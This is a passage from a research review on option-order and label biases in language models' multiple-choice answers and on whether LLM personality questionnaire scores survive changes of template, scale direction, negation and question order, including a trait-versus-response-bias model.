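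Lieberum and colleagues identified some of the heads that make the connection in the larger Chinchilla. "Content gatherer" heads move information from the text of the correct option to the end of the prompt. "Correct letter" heads use it to find the matching letter and raise that letter's probability. The researchers tested the role of such components with *activation patching*, in which they ran the model on one prompt, replaced part of its internal state with the state from another prompt, and checked whether the answer changed. Replacing 45 components was enough to recover most of the model's performance.

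The correct letter heads seem to respond partly to an option's place in the list, such as "second item", and partly to the letters A to D themselves. This account explained much less of their behavior when the labels were random letters. Lieberum and colleagues also describe some links between components as hypotheses.

Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, studied when two small models, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-8B, choose an answer's text and when they choose its letter. They trained *probes*, simple classifiers that try to read a piece of information from the model's internal state. Just after the last option, a probe could tell which text the model had chosen, but it could tell which letter the model would give only near the point where the answer begins. When they reassigned the letters and left the texts in place, the early signal stayed with the text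 and the late one followed the letter. These models apparently choose a text first and look up its letter afterwards, an order that was also supported by patching the internal states directly.

Unfamiliar labels make the second step harder. In *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) labelled options Q, Z, R and X. In two of their three models, the middle layers gave some probability to A, B, C and D, which were not in the prompt, and the models switched to Q, Z, R and X only in a late layer. A researcher who chooses odd labels to avoid a preference for A may make the task harder for the model.

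One conjecture is that position bias arises while the model compares the texts, and label bias while it looks up the letter. None of these studies traced a measured bias to either step, but some findings are suggestive. Chinchilla has "single letter" heads that mostly attend to one fixed letter whatever the correct answer is, and these could produce label bias. In Qwen 2.5, Wiegreffe and colleagues saw an early preference for A, which they think may reflect how common that token is in text. The best causal evidence comes from GPT-2, a much weaker model. Li and Gao, cited by Wiegreffe and colleagues, greatly reduced its preference for A by changing a single set of internal values.

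All of this work used questions with a correct answer, some as simple as naming a colour just stated in the prompt. It is still an open question whether a model chooses an option in the same way when no answer is correct, as with a personality item.

### When the first token and the written answer disagree

Studies of mechanism examine the point where the model is about to give a letter, but chat models often start with a word like "Sure" instead. If a model assigns a probability of 0.90 to "Sure", 0.05 to A and 0.03 to B, a method that compares only the letters' first-token probabilities records A, even if the model then chooses B in its text. When the letters have so little probability, a slight preference for one of them can decide the result.

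Wang and colleagues found that an example meant only to show the answer format changed the opinions recorded with a prompt from the study by Santurkar and colleagues. The prompt includes a dummy question that ends in "Answer: C". With this example, the largest Llama 2 chat model chose C about 85% of the time when measured by its first token, compared with 32% when the prompt had no example and told the model to start with a letter. The written answers were spread more evenly. When Wang and colleagues changed the example to "Answer: A/B/C", both the first-token and written answers shifted towards A and B.

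*Look at the Text* compared option-order bias in models' first-token answers and their written answers. On MMLU, the two disagreed 10.2% of the time for Mistral-7B and 56.8% for Gemma-7B. For Mistral-7B, both showed similar bias. For Gemma-7B and Llama-2-7B, which both had mismatch rates above 50%, the written answers were less biased than the first-token answers, even after the first-token answers were corrected with PriDe. PriDe adjusts the letter probabilities, which can't help if those probabilities don't predict what the model will write.

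Zheng and colleagues took their open models' answers from the probabilities of the option letters, so this method may have caused some of the label bias they found. But in *Look at the Text*, shuffling the options also changed written answers, and did so more than typos or swapped words. Llama-2-7B's written answers varied about a third less across orders than its answers from letter probabilities, scoring 0.68 rather than 1.04 on a scale where 0 means the same answer every time and 2 means an even spread over four options. Mistral scored 0.52 with both methods.

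### Clear and unclear answers

As with changes of template, confident answers should be more robust to changes of order. If a model prefers the letter A by two to one, as in the PriDe example, it will choose option A whenever it prefers the other option's text by less than two to one. A stronger preference for the text determines the answer in every order. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka similarly conjectured that order matters when a model is unsure between its top options. In one of their fragile questions, the two leading answers were "overpriced" and "expensive". Zheng and colleagues likewise found that PriDe mostly changed low-confidence answers, usually to the model's second choice.

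A November 2026 study by Khan and Logesh L shows how stable a current model can be when the answer is clear. They gave gemma4-31b, an open model from Google, three sets of classification questions and rotated the options through every cyclic order. They counted an answer as a flip if the model chose a different option text in at least one order.

| Task | Options | Questions | Answers that flipped |
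|---|---|---|---|
| Support tickets in a data format | 3 | 58 | 0% |
| Sentiment of a text | 3 | 106 | 0.9% |
| Type of hardware failure | 5 | 82 | 2.4% |

That is three flips in 246 questions. The questions were easy by design, because another language model wrote them and the researchers discarded any that it answered differently a second time. Laya, the small model in the same study, flipped on 25.8% of a larger set. When those questions are ranked by Laya's confidence, it flipped on 54% of the bottom third and 8% of the top third.

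Even stronger models change more answers when the questions are harder. *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models* (Song, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested current models on 1,700 questions from graduate-level subjects and law exams. Each option kept its letter when it moved, so the test measured the effect of order alone. Reversing the options changed 170 (10%) of the answers from OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol. Of these, 62 went from wrong to right, 56 from right to wrong, and 52 from one wrong answer to another, for a net gain of only six correct answers. GLM-5.3-Flash changed 620 answers, more than a third.

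Some of these changes would probably have happened without reordering, because models can give different answers to the same prompt. Song, Zheng and colleagues therefore also repeated the original order eight times. The contrast was clearest in twelve models built to choose directly among listed options, which gave the same answer in all eight repetitions for 92% to 100% of the questions. Across eight different orders, these models answered incorrectly at least once on 23% to 64% of the questions they had initially answered correctly.

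On personality and opinion items, answers that flip when the options are reordered are often the only visible sign of a problem, and summary scores may not reveal them. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) and *Bits or permutations?* (2026) show that if every option appears equally often in every position, a common measure of bias equals the share of questions that flip multiplied by how unevenly the answers to those questions fall across positions.

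Suppose a model changes its choice on 20% of two-option questions when the order is reversed, and picks the first position in 80% of its answers to those questions. The other questions contribute equally to both positions, so the first position gets 56% of all answers. That is 6 points above an even split, or 20% of the 30-point excess among the order-dependent questions. If the answers to those questions were divided equally between the two positions, the overall bias would be zero, although a fifth of all answers would still depend on the order.

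A researcher who tries only one alternative order will tend to underestimate how often answers flip when the options are reordered. For Laya's unstable questions with five options, two random orders revealed 56% of the flips and four revealed 92%.

The low flip rates for gemma4-31b probably don't carry over to value surveys, which often ask questions where a model has no obvious answer. Didenko and colleagues, for instance, wrote their questions so that both options would be legitimate. A flip on such a question might mean the model is indifferent between the options. This interpretation matters most for forced choices.

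## Do personality scores survive a new template or a reversed scale?

The main evidence in favor of these scores comes from Serapio-García and colleagues, who gave personality tests to 18 models, including versions of GPT, Llama 2, Mistral and Google's PaLM. They concluded that some models' scores are reliable and valid under specific prompts. When other researchers altered the template, reversed the scale or reordered the questions, many scores changed.

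### A population made from one model

Serapio-García and colleagues created their 1,250 simulated respondents per model by combining 50 short self-descriptions with different introductory phrases and answer scales. One description includes a favorite food, an absent father and a job in an animal shelter. The researchers told the model to respond in a way that matched the description, then asked it to rate a statement. The simulated respondents took a 300-item IPIP questionnaire, the 44-item Big Five Inventory and 11 tests of related characteristics. The researchers put each item in a separate prompt so that earlier answers could not influence later ones.

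One of their measures of reliability was *Cronbach's alpha*. It is high when respondents who score high on one item of a scale also tend to score high on the others:

$$\alpha = \frac{k}{k-1}\left(1 - \frac{\sum V_i}{V_{\text{total}}}\right)$$

Here k is the number of items, V_i is the variance of item i's scores across respondents, and V_total is the variance of the respondents' total scores. If ten items each have a variance of 1 and are unrelated, the totals have a variance of 10 and alpha is 0. If the same items rise and fall together perfectly, the totals have a variance of 100 and alpha is 1.

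For validity, a model's scores for the same trait on the two questionnaires had to correlate, and that correlation had to be at least 0.40 higher on average than the correlation between scores for different traits. The scores also had to relate to the other 11 tests at least as strongly as human scores do. A model had to pass every check. Larger models and those trained to follow instructions did best.

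Gupta, Song and Anumanchipalli (2023), in *Self-Assessment Tests are Unreliable Measures of LLM Personality*, object that this is like asking one person to take the test many times while pretending to be someone different each time. The objection matters if the claim is about the model's own character, because a model that consistently plays both shy and outgoing people will produce a high alpha, whatever character it has without a description. Even for simulated people, a high alpha may not be enough. *Beyond Persona Prompting* (2026) argues that simulated respondents should also reproduce the way items group into traits in human data, including on a questionnaire not used in training.

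Some effects of format also leave alpha unchanged. If a layout raised every answer by one point, the variances would stay the same, and so would alpha. Both example prompts from Serapio-García and colleagues list the scale from disagreement to agreement, and a researcher cannot tell from a high alpha what would happen if that order were reversed.

### Three templates in two directions

Gupta and colleagues tried this on ChatGPT and three Llama 2 chat models. They used 300 items, 60 for each trait, and three templates from earlier studies of model personality:

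- **Lettered options:** the statement comes first, followed by five options from "(A). Very Accurate" to "(E). Very Inaccurate".
- **Numbered options:** the scale comes first, from "1 = Very much like me" to "5 = Not like me at all", followed by the statement.
- **Number scale:** the prompt lists no options and asks for a number from 1 to 5, "with 1 being agree and 5 being disagree".

They then reversed the scale in each template, so that (A) meant "very inaccurate", for example. The average scores for extraversion were:

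| Template | Direction | ChatGPT | Llama 2 70B | Llama 2 13B | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lettered options | original | 4.57 | 4.23 | 3.98 | 3.71 |
| Lettered options | reversed | 4.02 | 4.17 | 3.97 | 2.93 |
| Numbered options | original | 3.22 | 2.93 | 2.68 | 2.87 |
| Numbered options | reversed | 3.72 | 3.31 | 3.41 | 3.02 |
| Number scale | original | 2.47 | 4.09 | 4.32 | 2.37 |
| Number scale | reversed | 3.60 | 3.63 | 3.28 | 4.70 |

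With the scale in its original direction, ChatGPT scored 4.57, 3.22 or 2.47 for extraversion, depending on the template. The human average is 3.41 in Song and colleagues' comparison data, so ChatGPT could look very extraverted, about average or introverted. The ranking of the models changed too. On the number scale, the smallest Llama model scored lowest in one direction and highest in the other.

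The templates differ in wording as well as layout, so wording may explain part of the gap between them. ChatGPT's scores on the other traits fell along with extraversion. Across the same three templates, its openness score went from 4.48 to 3.32 to 2.57, and its neuroticism score from 4.27 to 3.20 to 2.52. A change in personality would be unlikely to lower all five scores together. A simpler explanation is that some templates produce higher ratings than others, regardless of the statement.

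Gupta and colleagues also tested whether the differences between prompts could be due to chance. They found significant differences in 29 of 30 comparisons for ChatGPT, 26 for Llama 2 13B, 24 for the 7B model and 19 for the 70B model. Half of these comparisons concern reversal, but the paper describes them inconsistently, in one passage as comparing each template with its own reversal and in another as comparing the reversed templates with each other. The scores themselves are therefore better evidence of the effect of reversal.

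### Unstable trait or misread scale?

A score can shift because the model changed its answer, or because it kept writing the same number after the number's meaning had changed. The scores give a way to tell. The "always B" model from the first section scored 2 in one direction and 4 in the other. Whatever answer a model repeats, its two scores add up to six, and so do the averages over all items. ChatGPT's scores on the number scale fit this closely:

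| Trait | Original | Reversed | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 2.57 | 3.60 | 6.17 |
| Conscientiousness | 2.53 | 3.53 | 6.06 |
| Extraversion | 2.47 | 3.60 | 6.07 |
| Agreeableness | 2.68 | 3.22 | 5.90 |
| Neuroticism | 2.52 | 3.55 | 6.07 |

Llama 2 13B shows the same pattern with numbered options, where its openness score rose from 2.11 to 3.81. These averages don't prove that individual answers stayed the same, and any two scores near 3 would add up to about six. Still, the direction of the scale probably had little effect on which numbers either model chose. The models may have treated a high number as agreement, as many questionnaires do, or favored certain numbers regardless of the statement.

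In either case, the shift is weak evidence of an unstable trait, because the model's answers may have expressed the same thing both times, or nothing at all. But it shows that the template failed to measure a trait, and a researcher who used only one direction of the scale would not have seen this. Misreading doesn't explain every shift. Llama 2 7B's extraversion scores on the number scale, 2.37 and 4.70, add up to 7.07, so the numbers it wrote must have changed.

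### Consistent answers that ignore the items

Scores look more robust when the answer options are lettered. Llama 2 13B scored 3.98 for extraversion with the letters in one order and 3.97 in the other. However, with the letters reversed, all 60 of its neuroticism items scored exactly 4. ChatGPT's scores with reversed letters were almost as uniform, with a standard deviation of 0.18 for openness.

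The openness items include "Dislike changes", which should count against openness. If a model chose "moderately accurate" for every item, correct scoring would give it a mixture of 4s and 2s. Uniform 4s suggest that the models chose "moderately accurate" almost every time, and that the table reports raw agreement without flipping the scores of reverse-keyed items. The stable scores would then measure a willingness to agree. The main finding of Gupta and colleagues still holds, since agreement also changed with the template.

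Song and colleagues had already found a clearer case of this. They consider a personality score valid only if the model gives the same answers when the options are reversed, a property they call *option-order symmetry*. They tested five older models, the largest with 30 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), on about 1,000 items. None of the five had this symmetry with lettered options. Reversing the options lowered the neuroticism score of OPT-13B, a model from Meta, from 3.55 to 2.38.

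The four models that chose "very accurate" for every item once the letters were gone passed the test with identical scores on all five traits, down to the second decimal place. This follows from the scoring. If a share p of a trait's items is forward-keyed, a model that always chooses "very accurate" gets 5 points on those and 1 on the rest:

$$\text{score} = 5p + 1(1 - p) = 1 + 4p$$

All four models scored 3.38 for openness. This score reflects only the makeup of the questionnaire, in which about 60% of the openness items were forward-keyed. Because it is very close to the human average of 3.44, a researcher who looked only at the averages might have mistaken it for a sign of a humanlike personality.

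To confirm that the statements made no difference, Song and colleagues replaced them with an empty string, and the models' preferred answer stayed the same. They then applied Zhao and colleagues' contextual calibration, using the empty statement as the blank input. The answers became more varied, but the symmetry disappeared. For example, GPT-Neo's conscientiousness score was 3.14 in one order and 3.60 in the other.

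These models were not trained to follow instructions, so the result is weak evidence about current chatbots, but the warning about method still applies. *Large Language Models as Superpositions of Cultural Perspectives* (2023) makes the same point about values, noting that a model can appear stable across contexts simply because it gives the same response to every question.

### Negating the statement

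Reversing the meaning of a statement can expose a model that always agrees, which reversing the answer options can't do. A model that says yes to "I enjoy parties" should say no to "I don't enjoy parties". In *You don't need a personality test to know these models are unreliable*, Shu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) ran both checks on 17 models, asking whether they agreed with 693 statements from 39 questionnaires and allowing only two answers, such as yes and no.

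Fifteen of the models gave enough valid answers for the consistency checks. When the prompt asked for "No" or "Yes" instead of "Yes" or "No", all 15 kept more than 50% of their answers, the rate expected from guessing, and most kept over 70%. When the statements were negated, ten of the 15 did about as well as guessing or worse. A model that always says yes would keep 100% of its answers in the first check and score 0% in the second, so the high figures for option order partly reflect a tendency to agree.

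Only GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's FLAN-T5-XL reached 60% on all four of the study's checks, which also included answering true or false and handling a negation that avoids words like "not". Guessing gives 50%, so 60% is a low threshold, but the two GPT models were among the most capable in the study. GPT-4 kept 88% to 95% of its answers across eight changes of spacing, punctuation and separators. The 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model kept only 33% when the prompt ended in a question mark instead of a colon, though 94% of its replies were valid.

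Shu and colleagues also tried giving models a character to play. On average, even the sentence "You are a normal person" made answers to negated statements less consistent. A description of an extravert improved consistency on some extraversion questions but reduced it on others. This complicates the method of Serapio-García and colleagues, who gave every simulated respondent a description. High agreement between different items does not guarantee that a respondent would answer an item consistently when it is negated.

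### A depression score that depends on the order

Reversing the scale also changed scores in models from 2024. In *R.U.Psycho?*, Schelb, Garcia and colleagues (2025) gave three of these models the Beck Depression Inventory, a 21-question questionnaire. Each question has four options numbered 0 to 3, with higher numbers indicating more severe depression. In a second version, they inverted and renumbered the options so that higher numbers indicated less severe depression. They then converted the results back to the original scale. Each model gave 5,250 answers, or 250 complete questionnaires, while playing men and women with different names.

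With the answer options in their original order, Qwen scored in the normal range, GPT-4o mini in the range for mild mood disturbance, and Llama in the range for moderate depression. When the order was reversed, GPT-4o mini's and Llama's scores fell into less severe categories, while Qwen's rose slightly.

A moderate preference for later options or higher numbers fits these results better, because it would raise the depression score in the normal order and lower it in the inverted one. The models did not simply repeat the same numbers, since that would have turned their low scores into high ones. They also wrote their answers as text, so the shift can't come from reading first-token probabilities. On a clinical questionnaire, even a moderate bias can change the label a researcher gives the model.

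### Question order, size and reasoning

Question order can matter as well as option order. Tosato, Helbling and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Instability in LLM’s Personality Measurements*, collected over two million answers from 25 open models with 1 to 685 billion parameters, and added two Claude models for one experiment. They used the Big Five Inventory and the Short Dark Triad, a 27-item test of Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy. In the main experiment, each model answered the questions one at a time in a single conversation, in 250 random orders. The *temperature*, which controls how randomly a model chooses each token, was zero, so differences between a model's runs came from the order.

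Even models with over 400 billion parameters had standard deviations above 0.3 on the five-point scale. A model that answers a question with 4 in 90% of the orders and 5 in the other 10% has a standard deviation of 0.3 on that question. Such changes partly cancel out in a trait score. If eight items each have a standard deviation of 0.3 and vary independently, their average has a standard deviation of 0.3 / √8, or about 0.11. If they all move together, it stays at 0.3. For large models, this variation is much smaller than the two-point gap between ChatGPT's templates, but it could still reverse the ranking of two similar models.

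Question order affects answers only because the earlier questions and answers stay in the conversation, so giving each item its own prompt removes the effect. In a test with paraphrased questions, keeping the conversation made 19 smaller models much less consistent, but it made four models with at least 50 billion parameters more consistent, perhaps because they could match their earlier answers.

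Larger models varied less overall. They also gave more extreme answers, scoring higher on agreeableness and lower on psychopathy, for example. Tosato and colleagues point out that this may explain some of the models' stability, since a score near the end of the scale has less room to move.

Letting models reason in writing before answering made their answers vary more. This experiment used a temperature of 0.6 because reasoning models perform poorly at zero. Chance could therefore lead a model to different arguments, and so to different answers, in different runs. Many of the models also gave their final answers a higher probability. Earlier findings suggested that high-probability answers are more robust, and models that answered directly showed a moderate correlation of this kind. But after reasoning, a high probability may show only that the answer fits the argument the model has just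 written.

Tosato and colleagues tested whether the instability comes from asking a computer program about human experiences. They rewrote the questionnaires for language models, for example by changing "Is depressed, blue" to "Focuses on negative aspects". The answers varied about as much as before.

Huang and colleagues got a more favorable result. They tested 2,500 combinations of instructions, item wordings, languages, option labels and orders, according to the survey *Humanizing LLMs* (2025). Schelb and colleagues report that Huang's team found human questionnaires generally suitable for the large models it tested. The evidence on larger models is therefore mixed, and a 2023 study of ChatGPT isn't enough to resolve it.

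### Why profiles can repeat and still depend on the template

Several studies from 2026 report profiles that hardly change when the test is repeated. In *When Personality Meets Quantization*, Fu, Li and colleagues (2026) gave six open models a Myers-Briggs test, which sorts people into 16 types. Each model took it in its original form and in three compressed versions. Of the 24 results, 19 were ENFJ (extraverted, intuitive, feeling, judging) and the other five were ENTJ, which differs by one letter.

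*PTCBENCH* (Yu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested four models and two systems built on GPT-4o mini with a 60-item Big Five questionnaire. Scores varied very little over five runs, and neuroticism was consistently low to moderate. Scores can be just as repeatable when models play an assigned character. In *Simulating Eating Disorder Patients with LLMs* (2026), they typically varied by 2% to 4% between conversations for five of six models. Without an assigned character, different models' scores covered nearly the whole scale.

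There are exceptions, such as *A Comparative Study of Large Language Models and Human Personality Traits* (2025), which found volatile scores even on repeated tests. But repeatable profiles do not contradict the studies that changed the format. As a simplification, a score has three parts:

$$\text{score} = \text{trait} + \text{effect of format} + \text{chance}$$

Repeating the same prompt shows only how much the scores vary by chance. Even if they barely vary, the format could still have a large effect that is the same in every run. ChatGPT might always score 4.57 for extraversion with lettered options and 2.47 with the number scale. A study that used only one of these templates would report a stable profile.

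The effect of format also differs between models, so researchers can't remove it by subtracting a fixed amount. Reversing the number scale raised Llama 2 7B's extraversion score by 2.33 points and lowered Llama 2 13B's by 1.04.

How informative a repeatable profile is therefore depends on what changed between runs. Fu and colleagues used one template for their basic profiles and always took the most likely option, so rerunning the same model would give the same result by design. The agreement between compressed versions is more informative, but the template could have affected all of them in the same way. Yu and colleagues randomized the order of the five options for each item, so the small variation they found is some evidence that option order did not determine the average scores. Individual answers could still have changed and cancelled out, and randomizing option order does not test whether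 the profile would hold under different instructions.

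## How much of a personality profile is response bias?

The studies discussed so far gave the same test in several formats. A questionnaire with both forward- and reverse-keyed items can also reveal response bias through contradictory answers. If a model agrees with both "I worry about things" and "I keep my cool", its answers don't describe a consistent level of neuroticism. Meyer and colleagues used such contradictions to estimate how much of the variation between models comes from traits and how much from response bias.

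### Separating trait from bias

They describe each answer with an equation, in which respondent i can be a person or a model:

$$x_{ij} = m + k_j(\theta_i - m) + b_i + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

Here x_ij is the number respondent i gives for item j, before any recoding, and m is the midpoint of the scale (3 on a scale from 1 to 5). The respondent's trait level is θ_i. The keying k_j is +1 for a forward-keyed item and −1 for a reverse-keyed one. The response bias b_i is positive if the respondent leans towards the high end of the scale and negative if it leans towards the low end, and ε_ij is noise in that one answer.

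Without bias or noise, a respondent with an extraversion level of 4 would answer 4 to "Am the life of the party" and 2 to "Don't talk a lot". A bias of 0.5 would raise both answers, to 4.5 and 2.5 on average, whereas a higher level of extraversion would raise the first and lower the second.

Averaging over many items removes most of the noise. The mean answers to the forward-keyed items (F) and the reverse-keyed items (R) are then approximately:

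$$F = \theta + b \qquad\qquad R = 2m - \theta + b$$

Subtracting R from F eliminates the bias, and adding them eliminates the trait. Half the difference therefore estimates how far the trait lies from the midpoint, and half the sum, minus the midpoint, estimates the bias:

$$\hat{\theta} = m + \frac{F - R}{2} \qquad\qquad \hat{b} = \frac{F + R}{2} - m$$

Suppose a model's answers on a 1-to-5 scale average 4.2 on forward-keyed extraversion items and 3.8 on reverse-keyed ones. The trait estimate is 3 + 0.4/2 = 3.2, which is barely extraverted, and the bias is 4.0 − 3 = 1.0, which is large. A researcher who used only the forward-keyed items would report a score of 4.2 and the model would look extraverted, while using only the reverse-keyed items would give a recoded score of 6 − 3.8 = 2.2 and make it look introverted.

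More generally, if a share p of the items is reverse-keyed, the usual score after recoding is:

$$\text{score} = \theta + (1 - 2p)\,b$$

In the example, a test with a quarter of its items reverse-keyed would give a score of 3.7. Only a test with half of its items reverse-keyed would give 3.2, because the bias then cancels out.

The two means also show whether trait or bias varies more across a group of respondents. If respondents differ mainly in the trait, those with a high F have a low R, so the correlation between the means is negative. If they differ mainly in bias, F and R rise and fall together and the correlation is positive. Assuming that trait and bias are independent, the covariance of the two means is the variance of the bias minus the variance of the trait:

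$$\text{Cov}(F, R) = \sigma_b^2 - \sigma_\theta^2$$

Apart from noise, F and R each have a variance of σ_b² + σ_θ². Dividing the covariance by this sum gives the correlation ρ, and rearranging gives the share of the variation that comes from bias:

$$\frac{\sigma_b^2}{\sigma_\theta^2 + \sigma_b^2} = \frac{1 + \rho}{2}$$

A correlation of zero would mean that trait and bias contribute equally.

### Fifty-six models and 20,993 people

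Meyer and colleagues gave a 300-item IPIP questionnaire to 46 open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters and ten proprietary ones, including versions of Claude, GPT-5.4, Gemini and Grok. They asked each item in a new chat and compared the results with existing answers from 20,993 people. Between 40% and 60% of the items for each trait were reverse-keyed. The correlations between the forward and reverse means had opposite signs in the two groups:

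| Trait | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | +0.73 | −0.73 |
| Conscientiousness | +0.64 | −0.74 |
| Extraversion | +0.81 | −0.75 |
| Agreeableness | +0.61 | −0.69 |
| Neuroticism | +0.68 | −0.82 |

By the formula above, bias accounts for 81% to 90% of the variation between models, depending on the trait, and 9% to 16% of the variation between people.

Five of the models gave the same number for all 300 items. Without them, the correlations fall to 0.55–0.74, which still implies a bias share of about 78% to 87%. Many reverse-keyed items contain a word like "not", which language models often handle badly. Using only reverse-keyed items without negation changed the correlations by at most 0.08, so trouble with negation does not explain them either.

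In *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023) had already found the same kind of contradiction in older models. They subtracted the recoded reverse mean from the forward mean, which gives exactly twice Meyer and colleagues' bias. Halving that difference gives a bias of 0.3 for GPT-4 and 0.75 for GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, compared with an average near zero in over a million people. GPT-4's bias was larger than that of 89% of the people.

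All of these older models leaned towards agreement, but the biases in Meyer and colleagues' larger sample go in both directions, so a general tendency to agree can't explain them. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, also found no such tendency. Braun asked five models questions about legal texts, such as whether a clause was valid or void, and then reworded them as "Do you agree that this clause is valid?" and "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?" On 3,394 English questions, GPT-4o rejected the first option (here, "valid") 1,265 times with the neutral wording, 1,977 times with "agree" and 1,918 times with "disagree".

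Braun interprets the results as a preference for the word "no". But in the "disagree" version, a model had to answer "yes" to reject the option, so the counts better fit a tendency to reject whatever the question proposes. The other four models showed the same pattern in English. There was no consistent pattern in German or Polish.

Larger models were only slightly less biased. Among the open models Meyer and colleagues tested, the correlation between the size of the bias and the logarithm of the parameter count was between −0.14 and −0.25, and it was not statistically significant for any trait.

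The proprietary models did better. Their typical bias matched that of the median person on agreeableness and conscientiousness, and was about twice as large on openness and extraversion. Meyer and colleagues also compared them with the average of all the people and found that the models were more biased on every trait. The comparison with the median person is imperfect because noise in a person's answers makes that person's bias look larger than it is. Averaging over thousands of people reduces this noise but also cancels real biases that point in opposite directions. With only ten proprietary models, it is also hard to say how much they differ from one another.

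### Why biased answers look consistent

Psychologists often take agreement between the items of a test as evidence that the items measure the same thing. Response bias can produce this agreement even when the items share no underlying trait. If one model tends to pick high numbers and another tends to pick low ones, the first will score higher on every forward-keyed item, so the items will correlate.

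Meyer and colleagues use the term *response orthogonality* for including items on which the trait and the bias favor opposite answers. They measure it by the share of reverse-keyed items, and it is complete when half the items are reverse-keyed. The idea also applies to tasks such as choosing between a safe and a risky lottery, where a researcher can label the risky one B in some questions and A in others. A model that prefers risk will then switch letters, while a model that prefers the letter B will keep choosing B.

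The response model predicts how consistent the items should look. In a long test with a share p of reverse-keyed items, the average covariance between two recoded items is approximately:

$$\sigma_\theta^2 + (1 - 2p)^2\,\sigma_b^2$$

When a questionnaire has no reverse-keyed items, differences in response bias count fully toward the scores and look just like differences in a trait. Reverse-keying half the items cancels these differences, so the items can be consistent with each other only if the respondents really differ in the trait.

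To test this, Meyer and colleagues added 24 risk-taking scales and tasks, which 1,507 people had already completed, to the five personality traits, making 29 instruments in total. In the models' answers, instruments with a larger share of reverse-keyed items had lower average correlations between their items (r = −0.95). On instruments with few or no reverse-keyed items, the average correlation was 0.61 and Cronbach's alpha was between 0.85 and 0.96, a range psychologists would normally consider good or excellent. On balanced instruments, the average correlation fell to about zero.

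On one balanced task, alpha was −0.52. The response model allows negative values in short tests, because each item in a balanced test has one more partner with the opposite keying than with its own. For people, the correlation was only −0.41. Their answers were less consistent than the models' on forward-keyed instruments and more consistent on balanced ones.

This is a serious problem for studies that cite a high alpha as evidence that a model has a trait, because a high alpha means little unless the test is balanced. The evidence from tasks is less clear than the evidence from questionnaires. In one set of gambles, the position of the risky option depended on whether the gamble involved gains or losses, so a model that avoided risk with gains and sought it with losses, as many people do, could pick the same letter every time and appear biased.

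The pattern held under ten methods of asking the questions, with correlations from −0.83 to −0.95. Some methods kept earlier items in the conversation, some used token probabilities instead of text, and some reversed the answer scale for the whole test.

Reversing every scale doesn't help because the bias still affects all the items in the same way. A model that favors high numbers seems to agree with everything on the normal scale and disagree with everything on the reversed one, so the items remain just as consistent with one another. Averaging the scores from the two directions would cancel a preference for certain numbers, but not a preference for the words "very accurate" wherever they appear on the scale, which Song and colleagues found in four older models.

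Meyer and colleagues suggest reversing the scale for only half of the items, but they have not tested this. It could distinguish a preference for certain numbers from a trait without writing new statements, but a preference for the label "very accurate" would still look like a trait.

### What the bias shares leave open

The 81% to 90% figure describes differences between models, so it does not rule out a trait that all the models share. Suppose every model had an agreeableness level of 4, and their biases ranged from −0.5 to 0.5. Bias would account for all the variation in their scores, even though every model would be agreeable.

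The trait estimates are better evidence on this point. They cluster near the midpoint for all five traits, which suggests that the models in this sample share no strong profile. But most of the models are open, half of them with at most about 7.5 billion parameters, and a model that gives the same answer to every item gets a trait estimate of exactly 3 by construction. The clustering is therefore weaker evidence about the most capable chatbots.

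The bias share also differs from the share of bias in the final scores of a balanced questionnaire. The neuroticism test had 33 forward-keyed and 27 reverse-keyed items, so p is 0.45 and only a tenth of the bias remains in the usual score. With a correlation of 0.68, the variance of the bias is about five times that of the trait. The bias variance shrinks by a factor of 100 in the final score, so bias makes up only about 5% of the variation that is not noise. On a test with only forward-keyed items, it would make up 84%.

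The conclusion that profiles are "largely a measurement artifact" therefore applies best to unbalanced tests. On a balanced test, recoding removes most of the bias, but the remaining trait differences between models are small. In Gupta and colleagues' study, changing the prompt template moved ChatGPT's extraversion score by two points, and a shift like that could easily exceed the differences between models.

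Meyer and colleagues acknowledge several other limits. They used a temperature of zero and treated each model as a single respondent without an assigned character. Sampling several answers might change the results, though they doubt it would change them much. Their equation leaves out other habits, such as preferring the middle or the extremes of a scale.

They also used instruments written for people. An item like "I like to go to parties" assumes a body and a social life, so a score near the midpoint may mean that the question doesn't suit a language model rather than that the model has no stable dispositions. They leave open which explanation is right.

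### Can a stable profile be a stable bias?

A September 2026 study seems to suggest the opposite. In *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling*, Shao, Tao and colleagues (2026) gave nine models, including versions of Claude, GPT-5.4, Gemini and DeepSeek, seven questionnaires with 157 items in total. The questionnaires covered topics including personality, moral values and attitudes to social hierarchy. Each model completed them five times in English and five times in Chinese, with every item in a separate request.

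The answers were distinctive enough to identify the models. Shao and colleagues trained software on four of the five runs and tested whether it could identify the model behind each set of answers in the fifth. It was right 81% to 83% of the time, compared with 11% for random guessing. When trained on one language and tested on the other, it was right up to 78% of the time in one direction and 73% in the other.

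The models could also answer "N/A" if an item had no stable equivalent for an AI. After up to five attempts, 13% of the items had no usable answer. This share ranged from 2% for Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite to 38% for DeepSeek-V3.2. The pattern of missing answers alone was enough to identify the model 67% to 78% of the time.

None of this shows that the models differ in their traits, because a model that answered 4 to every item would also be easy to recognise in every run and in both languages. Meyer and colleagues found that a model's bias tends to keep the same direction and size within a questionnaire, so a stable profile could be largely bias. Shao and colleagues recoded the reverse-keyed items but did not estimate bias separately.

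Shao and colleagues tried a second prompt, but it was almost the same as the first. The wording changed from "You are now completing the" questionnaire to "Please complete the following" questionnaire, and the answer options kept their order. Some answers still shifted. Scores changed most on the moral values questionnaire, and the share of missing answers changed most on the Big Five questionnaire. The two prompts were also two months apart, so model updates could have caused part of the change. Shao and colleagues conclude that the profiles are neither arbitrary products of the prompt nor independent of it. They never tried a very different format, so their data are better evidence that the profiles depend on the prompt than that the profiles aren't arbitrary products of it.

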